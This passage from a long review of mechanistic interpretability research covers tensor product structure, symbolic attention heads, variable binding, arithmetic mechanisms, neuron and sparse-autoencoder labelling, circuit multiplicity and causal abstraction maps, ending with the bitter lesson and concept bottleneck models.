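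They also checked whether the edits followed grammar or only counted words. Consider these two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both, moving "popular" next to "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place, but the two moves differ grammatically. On the present-tense task, each edit worked every time on sentences of its own kind and never on the other kind. In sentences with relative clauses ("who advises the ambassador"), the edit for the other kind sometimes worked, in one case 61 per cent of the time. So GPT-OSS's vectors reflect grammar, but word order also matters in some sentences.

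### Combined parts or a separate vector for every pair

A network could pass all these tests and still lack parts in the sense that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. Suppose it has unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". The formula can still fit them, because each pair has its own cell in the tensor product table and *W* can turn each cell into any vector. Subtracting one pair and adding another would also work in such a network, so the successful edits don't rule out this possibility. McCoy and colleagues confirmed the problem by building a network with a random vector for every pair, which the formula fitted well.

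They therefore left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. In the list tasks, for instance, they fitted it on lists that never had C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. If the network combines a general vector for "C" with a general vector for "third", the formula can predict the missing pair from lists with C in other places and lists with other items in third place, but it can't if the pair has its own unrelated vector. As expected, it failed on missing pairs in the network with random vectors and succeeded in one that the researchers had built from tensor products.

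They compared the results with a generous estimate of how often guessing would succeed. Suppose a list has six letters, and the data used to fit the formula never had A, C and D in the places they occupy here. The formula could still place the other three letters correctly, leaving only A, C and D to be guessed. Three letters can fill three gaps in 3! = 6 ways, so a guess would be right one time in six. For *n* missing pairs of letter and place, the chance is 1/*n*!, which is about 4 per cent for four.

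The formula clearly beat this baseline in 11 of the 12 list settings, in the middle layers of all seven language models, and on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence because it distinguishes shared parts from a long list of unrelated pairs.

The formula often succeeded only with a penalty for using more dimensions than it needed. In preliminary tests on three language models with five missing pairs, it got nothing right without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent right with it. The result still holds, because restricting the formula can't create shared parts that the network lacks. But the failure without the penalty confirms that a formula can fit the examples almost perfectly without capturing how the network combines the parts.

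Arithmetic was the exception among the GPT-OSS tasks. In a preliminary test with two missing pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 8 to 43 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy may have been low because there are only ten digits and the researchers left three of them out of each position, so there was little data to fit the formula. Or GPT-OSS may not combine numbers and positions in this way.

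### What the formula leaves unexplained

The researchers chose the roles, and roles that fit well may not be the ones the network uses. If a network stored only left-to-right positions, two-way roles would fit it equally well, because they include the same information. For the Python task, the successful set had 3,771 roles and the two-way set had 1,329, so some of the successful set's advantage could come from flexibility. Several other proposed ways of binding vectors are special cases of the formula, and the results don't distinguish between them. The inputs also followed templates, so the researchers could guess sensible roles in advance, whereas someone studying ordinary conversation would have no such list of roles.

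McCoy and colleagues also don't explain how a network produces these vectors. They compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow. The formula supplies vectors for 7 + −6 × 3, but it doesn't explain how GPT-OSS then multiplies and adds. The evidence is about how networks represent a problem, and they might solve it in a way that looks nothing like a symbolic procedure.

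### Attention heads that handle variables

Other researchers have studied the procedure itself. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. They gave models lines of meaningless fragments:

```
iac    ilege  iac
ptest  yi     ptest
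ks     ixe    ?
```

The answer is "ks", because the third item repeats the first, a pattern called ABA. Other problems used ABB. The fragments were random, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering which ones usually go together. Given two examples, the language model Llama-3.1 70B was right 95 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues found three stages. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third item with the other two and pass on mainly the position of the match and little about the item itself. The result works like a variable meaning "same as the first". In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" collect this variable from the completed lines and predict it for the unfinished one. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" look up the item in that position, which is "ks".

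To test this, the researchers compared two prompts with the same correct answer, "ks". One ends in "ks ixe" and follows the pattern ABA, and the other ends in "ixe ks" and follows ABB. Copying the answer from the second run into the first would change nothing, but copying the variable "same as the second" should make the first run produce "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. Copying the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads did shift the model's scores towards "ixe". Removing the heads of any one stage quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero, whereas removing the least relevant heads from the same layers did so only when almost none were left.

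Llama keeps track of "same as the first", as any system that solves this problem must somehow do. It is more striking that the steps are separate, happen in a fixed order, and recur in other models. Yang and colleagues tested 13 models and found all three kinds of head in every one except the versions of GPT-2, which also did badly on the task. They found the same three stages in problems about letter sequences and about synonyms and antonyms, although the heads involved weren't always the same.

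The variables aren't completely abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads also carry some information about which fragments are present. But a probe trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of fragments was more than 98 per cent accurate with different ones, so part of each vector represents the pattern regardless of the content.

These heads seem to form during training, and the examples in a prompt then seem to activate them. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families and copied activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with fewer. This raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent on prompts with no examples and from 17 to 88 per cent on prompts with one.

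### How models remember which items belong together

To understand "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a language model has to connect each person with the right food. According to earlier research described by Yang and colleagues, models do this by adding a vector to each item that works like an index number, so "Ann" and "pie" might both carry "2". Adding is enough because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so "Ann" and "pie" don't get mixed together in one sum. This arrangement is closer to the registers of an ordinary computer than Smolensky thought natural for a network.

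*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models retrieve answers only partly by position. Under the usual positional explanation, a model asked who loves pie finds that pie is in the second clause and looks up the person there. The paper compared this mechanism with two others, a lexical one that finds the answer through the item named in the question, and a "reflexive" one that uses a pointer to the answer itself.

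They designed pairs of prompts for which the three mechanisms predict different answers:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the vector at its last token with the one from the second prompt:

| What the copied vector carries | New answer to the first prompt |
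|---|---|
| The position "second clause" | Jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | Tea |

With 20 clauses, position was decisive near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers of a small Gemma model from Google. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring clauses, suggesting that position gave only a rough location. The other two mechanisms compensated by being more exact. The model relied more on pointers when the answer came first in its clause, and more on the lexical mechanism when it came last. In "Tim loves tea", for example, the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so the vector for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. The model therefore can't find "Tim" by searching for a vector that contains information about tea.

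To check that the pointer wasn't simply the answer, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't appear in the first. If the copied vector contained the answer, the model would output "cod", but it didn't. When they copied the vector from one layer later, the model did output "cod", which suggests that it follows the pointer between the two layers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one equation and measured how well it predicted the probabilities that the Gemma model gave to each possible answer after such a swap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combination scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 scored by treating all answers as equally likely. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

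These results limit what we can conclude from DISCOVER. McCoy and colleagues used lists of no more than six items, for which a role such as "second" can be almost exact. In a list of 20, "eleventh" partly overlaps with "tenth" and "twelfth". Filler text makes this worse. When the researchers spread 10,000 tokens of it between the clauses, the Gemma model had almost no usable information about position for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. An ordinary program that stores 20 names in 20 registers can retrieve the middle ones as reliably as the others.

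### Arithmetic by heuristics and rotation

Arithmetic is the best-known example of a task that networks can do without following the symbolic procedure people learn. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and make answers that fit it more likely.

Suppose that when a model is given 36 + 59, some neurons respond to numbers of about this size and add 1 to the score of every answer from 90 to 99, while others respond to the last digits and add 1 to the score of every answer ending in 5. Only 95 gets both points, so the model picks it, even though no neuron has added the two numbers or carried a 1. If the neurons for one range are missing, the model will make mistakes only in that range, unlike someone who has learned the general method.

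The individual neurons are also hard to describe neatly. The study labels one of them as favouring results between 4 and 6 and results that match the pattern "005". The ten numbers this neuron favours most include "5", "05" and "005", but the other seven include 948, 324 and 801, so the label describes only part of what the neuron does.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three medium-sized language models use a different method to add. The models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles, and add by rotating around it. One circle works like a clock face with ten hours, spaced 36 degrees apart. The number 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees, so their sum is at 432 degrees. That is 72 degrees past a full turn, the position of 2, which is the last digit of 12. The models use circles of other sizes to work out the rest of the answer.

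Rotation works for every pair of numbers on the circle, so it doesn't support the idea that networks only memorise cases. But it uses continuous angles, whereas a schoolchild would use digits and carrying. The bag of heuristics is harder to reconcile with a symbolic account because no single rule in it covers every case.

Neither finding directly contradicts DISCOVER. The formula learns its own vector for each number, and those vectors could lie on a helix. A model could also store "7 in the first place and 5 in the second" as tensor products and then add the numbers with heuristics. But arithmetic was the GPT-OSS task on which the formula failed with missing pairs, and other researchers have found that models do arithmetic by methods unlike those of a symbolic program. That may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that the results for sentences and code also hold for numbers.

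### Failures on new combinations

If networks combine fillers and roles systematically, they should handle a familiar word in an unfamiliar position, but many have failed to. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, who trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks whose training data contained "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Fodor and Pylyshyn said no human speaker has this gap in ability.

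The tests with missing pairs don't contradict this, because the researchers withheld those pairs from the formula, not from the networks. GPT-OSS's training data presumably included the words in every position. The tests therefore show that its vectors for familiar combinations share parts, but not that it could build a suitable vector for a new combination.

McCoy and colleagues explain how training might give a network well-organised vectors for the combinations it meets without giving it a procedure for making new ones. They compare this to word2vec, an older system that stores one vector for each word. After training, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec is only a lookup table. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, its vector would be arbitrary, because training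 would not have adjusted it. Transformers are much more complex than lookup tables, so McCoy and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate.

Large language models do much better on new combinations than the networks in the early studies. Griffiths and colleagues mention a model that wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have occurred in its training. They also report that systems for images and text still struggled in 2025 to match objects to their properties, combine many attributes, and handle rare combinations. Changing a network's design hasn't been enough to solve such problems. Meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks that require recombining familiar parts, has helped even small networks.

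The newer results do not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that nothing about networks guarantees systematic thought. They show that systematic structure is common in large trained networks but can be absent or incomplete when the training, network size or task is different.

### Whether the structure comes from symbolic data

McCoy and colleagues agree with Griffiths and colleagues that symbolic structure in a network may depend on training data produced by symbolic systems. In their list tasks, a short rule generated every training example, and the networks encoded order much less strictly when the rule made order irrelevant. This fits the idea that a network learns whatever structure its training rewards.

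However, symbolic data isn't enough. Griffiths and colleagues cite studies in which networks learned from perfectly systematic examples and still failed to generalise systematically. GPT-2 also learned from ordinary text, yet Yang and colleagues found no robust evidence of abstraction heads in it. But McCoy and colleagues found tensor product structure in the full-stop vectors of its largest version, so a model can store word order well without the mechanisms to reason with variables. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* reports that the ability to carry a pattern from one domain to another depends strongly on training data, training settings and model size.

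The amount of data matters too. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models learn from trillions. Models trained on about as much text as a person learns from have had much weaker language skills. Large networks may form symbolic structure without built-in symbols, but they seem to need far more examples than a person does. It is therefore possible that people start with some of that structure.

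These experiments can't show whether networks need symbolic data to form symbolic structure, because all the networks learned from letters, words or code. A better test would use a network that learns to drive from video alone, with no captions or written rules. Researchers could look for a vector for "pedestrian" that combines in the same way with the vectors for "on the road" and "on the pavement". They could then fit a formula for how the vectors combine, using only some of the combinations, and check whether it predicts the rest.

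## Can a part of a network be given one correct symbolic description?

If a symbolic description passes every test that researchers give it, other descriptions may still pass the same tests. The researchers who fitted tensor product formulas to GPT-OSS, for example, chose the roles themselves, and other roles might have fitted equally well. The problem arises even when people name a single neuron, and it gets worse when they try to match a whole network to an algorithm.

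### Naming single neurons

The simplest symbolic description of a neuron is a name for the things that activate it. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, found names by comparing a neuron's activity with outlines that people had drawn around objects in images. If a neuron was most active in the areas outlined as lamps, the method named it "lamp". The method could use only the names in the labelled images, and outlining objects takes a lot of work.

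Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University searches a much larger vocabulary with a neuro-symbolic method called concept induction. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, highways and skyscrapers. They tried to name each of the 64 neurons in a late layer.

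For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum, and the images that activated it to at most 20 per cent. Each image came with a list of the objects in it, which the network never saw. The researchers linked these objects to a hierarchy of about 2 million concepts from Wikipedia. A logic program then searched the hierarchy for the description that best separated the two groups of images, using a score called coverage:

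(active images that fit the description + inactive images that don't) ÷ all images in both groups

Suppose 10 images activate a neuron and 90 do not. A description that fits 9 of the active images and 3 of the inactive ones has a coverage of (9 + 87)/100 = 0.96. But a description that fits no images would score 0.90, so high coverage can be weak evidence that a description is right when few images activate the neuron.

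In the last step, the researchers searched Google Images for each name and gave the new images to the network. They counted a name as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its images activated the neuron. For neuron 1, the program had proposed "cross walk", and 165 of 186 new images of cross walks (89 per cent) activated it. "Bushes" had a coverage of 0.993 for the same neuron, but only 48 per cent of the new images of bushes activated it.

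Concept induction produced confirmed names for 20 of the 64 neurons. Dalal and colleagues compared it with CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from 20,000 common English words, and with GPT-4, which they asked what the images that activated each neuron had in common. CLIP-Dissect produced confirmed names for 8 neurons and GPT-4 for 27. The researchers still prefer concept induction because it found the largest number of different names (19, compared with 14 for GPT-4) and because people can follow its reasoning. Every method left more than half of the neurons without a confirmed name.

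### False alarms

The 80 per cent rule tests only a neuron's recall as a detector for a concept, which is the share of images of the concept that activate it. It does not test the neuron's precision, which is the share of activating images that show the concept. A neuron that every image activated would therefore pass the rule under any name. Neuron 1 was also active for 29 per cent of the images that came from searches for other names.

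In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured how often neurons are active for images that don't match their labels. The neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip that divides a highway, was active for 96 per cent of images of central reservations and 85 per cent of other images. Counting only activations above 60 per cent of the neuron's maximum reduced the second figure to 3 per cent, though a stricter threshold can also miss more images that do match the label.

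Requiring several neurons to be active at once also helped. Four neurons responded to skyscrapers:

| Neurons that must all be active | Skyscraper images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99% | 55% |
| 22 and 63 | 97% | 36% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95% | 29% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 81% | 13% |

This is what one would expect if the network spreads "skyscraper" over many neurons, so that no single neuron deserves the name.

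Even these figures overstate how reliable the names are. About 12 per cent of images without a buffet activated the "buffet" neuron above 20 per cent of its maximum. The share of such detections that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are, so it can be far higher than the upper limit of about 12 per cent that Dalal and colleagues infer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet. Even if all 100 activate the neuron, so will about 1,200 of the other 9,900, and 92 per cent of the detections will be wrong.

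### Automatic names for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name. Researchers usually show a language model the passages that activate a feature most and ask it for an explanation. They then check whether a language model can predict when the feature will be active, given only the explanation.

Researchers run this check in several ways. In "simulation", the judging model predicts the feature's activation on each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In "detection", the model picks out the passages that contain an activating word. In "fuzzing", it receives passages with some words marked and picks out those where the marked words activate the feature.

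These tests check whether the name predicts the activation, whereas Hitzler's group checked whether the activation predicts the concept, so precision and recall are swapped. Suppose a feature is active on words for any kind of vehicle. The name "cars" has low recall because it misses "bus" and "tram". The name "transport" has low precision because it also predicts activation on "ticket" and "timetable".

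Recall alone is also a poor score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proves that adding labels at random cannot lower it. If a neuron is active for ten images and six show a cross walk, the recall of "cross walk" is 60 per cent. Wrongly labelling a random half of all the other images as cross walks would raise it to about 80 per cent.

Fuzzing and detection penalise both kinds of error. A common summary score is the chance that the judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. This score doesn't depend on how rare the feature is, so it can be high even when most of the activations a name predicts don't happen, as with the buffet neuron.

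A good score also doesn't show that the network learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights in the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) with random numbers. These random networks can't do anything useful with language. They trained sparse autoencoders on the random networks' activations, had Llama-3.1 70B name 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the names by fuzzing.

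In many settings the names scored about as well as names for the trained models' features. The gap was clear in the smallest models but nearly disappeared in the largest. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests an explanation. In a random network, "dog" still starts as the same vector each time, and the layers preserve much of the difference between it and other words. A sparse autoencoder can then find a feature that is active on "dog", and a language model can correctly name it "the word dog". The name is accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

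Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of a feature's activity over different words does distinguish trained models from random ones. A feature active only on "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in random models. High entropy isn't proof of an abstract concept, though, since a feature equally active on eight unrelated words also has 3 bits.

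In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, or let its feature directions turn only about 37 degrees from random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. In a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Not all of the restricted features were really random, because a direction can learn a good deal of structure by turning 37 degrees. Still, the restrictions should have made the features much worse, and they barely changed these scores.

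They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs all reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found mostly the common features. If real networks are similar, a sparse autoencoder is most likely to miss features for rare events, such as a pedestrian carrying a stop sign.

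### Many algorithms in one small network

Researchers look for an algorithm to explain how a network gets from its input to its answer, because a list of names doesn't explain this. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would lead them to only one algorithm. They used networks small enough to check huge numbers of possible explanations.

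Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler steps compute it, such as "at least one, but not both" and "*x* without *y*, or *y* without *x*".

A made-up network shows how two readings can fit the same numbers. It has two neurons, P and Q, and it outputs 1 whenever they differ:

| *x* | *y* | P = 2*x* + *y* | Q = *x* + 2*y* | Output |
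|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

On one interpretation, P being 2 or more means that *x* is 1, Q being 2 or more means that *y* is 1, and the network computes whether *x* and *y* differ. On another, P being 1 or more means that at least one input is 1, Q being 3 means that both are, and the network computes "at least one, but not both". Both interpretations are correct for all four inputs.

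Swapping activations between runs, as in the interchange tests for causal abstraction, shows that both accounts fail. If P takes its value of 1 from the input (0, 1) while the network runs on (0, 0), the output is 1. It should be 0 on the *x*-and-*y* account, because P still means "*x* is 0". The other account fails when P takes its value of 0 from (0, 0) while the network runs on (0, 1).

Méloux and colleagues found that such tests don't always identify a single description. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and searched it in two ways. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and then for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, they started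 with an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its steps under swaps. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one perfect match. These counts are too low because the researchers had to leave out the larger circuits.

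There may be so many explanations partly because a network with a trivial task has a lot of spare capacity. There is some evidence for this, since the number of explanations fell as the researchers trained a network on more logic functions at once, but it didn't fall noticeably further beyond four functions. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

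In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". After finding one circuit, the researchers searched for a second, penalising reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each produced the right name every time with the rest of the model switched off, but they shared only 96 connections, about 4 per cent of the two combined.

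Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task while the model runs normally. One of their results makes this doubtful and suggests that a circuit that can do a task alone may not be how the whole network does it. When they removed circuit A from the full model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing between the two names, although 93 per cent of circuit B remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or circuit B gives the right answers only when the rest of the model is disabled.

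Different circuits could also carry out the same computation in different places, as two copies of a program do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work that found interchangeable parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) calls this possibility the strongest objection to its own study of competing circuits, but reports that the circuits it found were not functionally interchangeable. Duplication therefore explains some of the variety among circuits but not all of it, and it doesn't explain Méloux and colleagues' two XOR algorithms, which use different steps.

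### Matching any network to any algorithm

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be as complex as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as with text.
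- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A researcher might claim that, in a network that adds three numbers, some layer stores the sum of the first two. Since every input has its own activations, the map between activations and variables can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from its activations, calculate 1 + 2 = 3, and output that 3 as the variable stored in the layer. The researcher then replaces the 3 with 9, the value from a run on (4, 5, 6). The map converts the edited variables back into activations that lead to the output 9 + 3 = 12, such as a vector close to the one for (3, 4, 5). The swap succeeds even if the network never adds the first two numbers separately,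 because the map has done the addition.

The proof only shows that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could train one. They used GPT-2's name task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm stores whether the giver in the second sentence is the first or second person mentioned and outputs the other name. The map was a separate neural network of up to eight layers that can run in both directions.

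Only the two larger models learned this task. But with a complex enough map, the algorithm matched models of every size, including models with random weights, for which the swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The small models matched the algorithm better before training than after. Since an untrained network can pass this test perfectly, passing it is no evidence of what a trained network computes.

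The trained maps couldn't match every algorithm. Another task gives two pairs of vectors and asks whether the vectors within each pair are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On this task, an algorithm that copies the first vector scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect a larger map would have done better.

### Ways to choose between descriptions

Philosophers met an older form of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. If any mapping between physical and computational states counts, far too many objects carry out far too many computations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that the definition of causal abstraction must limit which maps are allowed. They argue that the best way to study these limits is to ask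 which explanations generalise and predict.

Many researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't work like a lookup table. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, this restriction made the match a more useful measure. With a linear map, the match to the 410-million-weight model was poor at first and improved roughly as the model learned the task.

But networks may store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. On the task with pairs of vectors, linear maps matched the expected algorithm well in early layers but much less well in the third, while non-linear maps matched it in all three. We can't tell from the scores whether the third layer no longer held the variable or held it in a form that a linear map can't reach. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the network itself, so they too may have been solving part of the task.

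Simple maps don't guarantee a single interpretation either. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of interpretations per circuit, even though each map in their search only divided one neuron's activations into ranges.

Testing a map on held-out cases is probably the best single safeguard, because it works for maps of any complexity. A lookup table is no use for an input that isn't in it. Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear map on names it hadn't seen in training, and it failed. McCoy and colleagues used the same idea when they withheld pairs of fillers and roles from their formula.

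The value of a held-out test depends on what the researchers hold out. The maps that matched random networks had also passed a test on new sentences, but those sentences used familiar names. Circuits have a related weakness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing a concept's examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and that an explanation can seem faithful on the data used to find it but fail on other data.

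Held-out cases also can't distinguish between explanations that are correct on every input. XOR has only four inputs, and all of Méloux and colleagues' perfect circuits give the correct output for all four.

**Shorter descriptions.** Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation that works is enough to settle on one. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether a completely different explanation should be dismissed because it has one more node. The two accounts of P and Q above are also about equally short, so simplicity doesn't clearly favor either.

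"Smallest" also has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit. In the weaker kinds, removing any single part breaks the circuit, but removing several at once may not. For example, if one part adds 5 to the score for "stop" and another subtracts 5, removing either changes the score, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Chen and colleagues searched for very small circuits and found one for the name task with only three connections. None of the three was essential, because the researchers could rule out any one of them and still find another good circuit.

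Simplicity is a more useful criterion if it covers the map as well as the algorithm. A short algorithm is not a short explanation if it takes an eight-layer network to translate it, and counting the map's size along with the algorithm's would penalize the matches with random networks. Researchers would still have to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that years of debate over the same question about probes never produced an agreed answer.

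### What makes a description faithful

These rules rest on the assumption that there is a best description to find, which Williams and colleagues question. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, and a part at one level usually has its own mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues think the same applies to networks. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does, and different divisions may suit different purposes.

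Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more confident that there is a definite explanation to find. They argue that a network that generalises contains its own explanation in the steps it uses to compute its answers. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which is much the same as the fidelity of extracted rules, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's at each layer.

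This distinction is right, but Sutter and colleagues' result still applies. An explanation's intermediate step might be "`red_light` is true", while the network's is a list of several thousand numbers. Comparing the two requires a map between them, and if any map is allowed, almost anything can be made to match. Explanatory faithfulness is therefore a meaningful standard only with a rule about which maps are allowed.

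Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the person who needs it, because people understand explanations through concepts they already have. A compressed computer file is shorter than the original, but it doesn't help anyone understand the original. The precision needed also depends on the purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a safety guarantee needs a much more exact one. Using a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are linear and rarely active, so the features it finds are partly a product of those assumptions.

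So the two papers are closer than they seem. A network performs one definite computation, but several descriptions of it can be faithful at different levels of detail. For example, "the car stopped because of a red light" and a list of the attention heads involved can both be correct. Méloux and colleagues' explanations are harder to reconcile because the researchers deliberately kept the level of detail and the purpose the same. They compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. If two descriptions of a network give the same predictions for every input and intervention, an engineer can use either.

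Researchers can rarely test every input and intervention, so descriptions that agree so far may disagree later. In a driving network, for example, `red_light` and `brake_lights_ahead` could both pass every swap test if the two always appear together in the test images. But they make opposite predictions about a red light on an empty road, so they can't be two levels of one explanation. Researchers need an image of that scene to choose between them.

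## What does symbolic structure cost or add in performance?

A system that people can read from the start is a real alternative to an opaque network only if it performs about as well. Such a system is appealing because researchers often can't settle on one correct description of an opaque network. But if a carmaker gets clearly better results from an opaque network, it will probably use that network, and someone will still have to explain it.

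### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the best-known case against building human knowledge into AI, argues that over 70 years of research, general methods that use a lot of computing power have beaten methods that rely on people's understanding of the task. Built-in knowledge helps at first, and it would be one of the only ways to improve performance if computing power stayed fixed. But because computing keeps getting cheaper, built-in knowledge eventually stops helping and can even get in the way, and methods that rely on search or learning overtake those that depend on it.

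In Sutton's first example, a chess program that searched enormous numbers of positions beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Critics reply that some of the most successful systems contain symbols. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in *Nature* in November 2025, cites Stockfish, the best chess program, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowed moves. But Sutton told *Nature* that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

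Stockfish is a weaker counterexample to Sutton's argument than it seems, because he counts search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. A tree of allowed moves contains the rules of chess but no advice about how to play well. Sutton objects to building in human ways of thinking about the world, such as ideas about space, objects and symmetry. `red_light` and `pedestrian_in_path` are ideas of this kind. So the symbols that have done best in competition would not help people understand how a network represents the road.

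### The accuracy of concept bottleneck models

Sutton's essay is only about performance. A hospital might accept a slightly less accurate X-ray grader if radiologists could correct its concepts, so it matters how much accuracy the grader loses by using concepts.

A concept bottleneck model can't be more accurate than its concepts allow, unless extra information leaks through its concept scores. The loss in accuracy can be small if the concepts cover everything that matters. Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that their bottleneck models were competitive with ordinary networks on knee X-rays and birds, for which experts already had good lists of concepts.

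In Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark, the effect of symbolic structure on performance depended on the task. The ordinary network gave better answers than DeepProbLog and the concept bottleneck model on driving scenes, but much worse ones on sums of digits, where DeepProbLog had the exact rule for addition. However, DeepProbLog misclassified nearly all the digits, so its symbols made it more accurate without making it any easier to understand.

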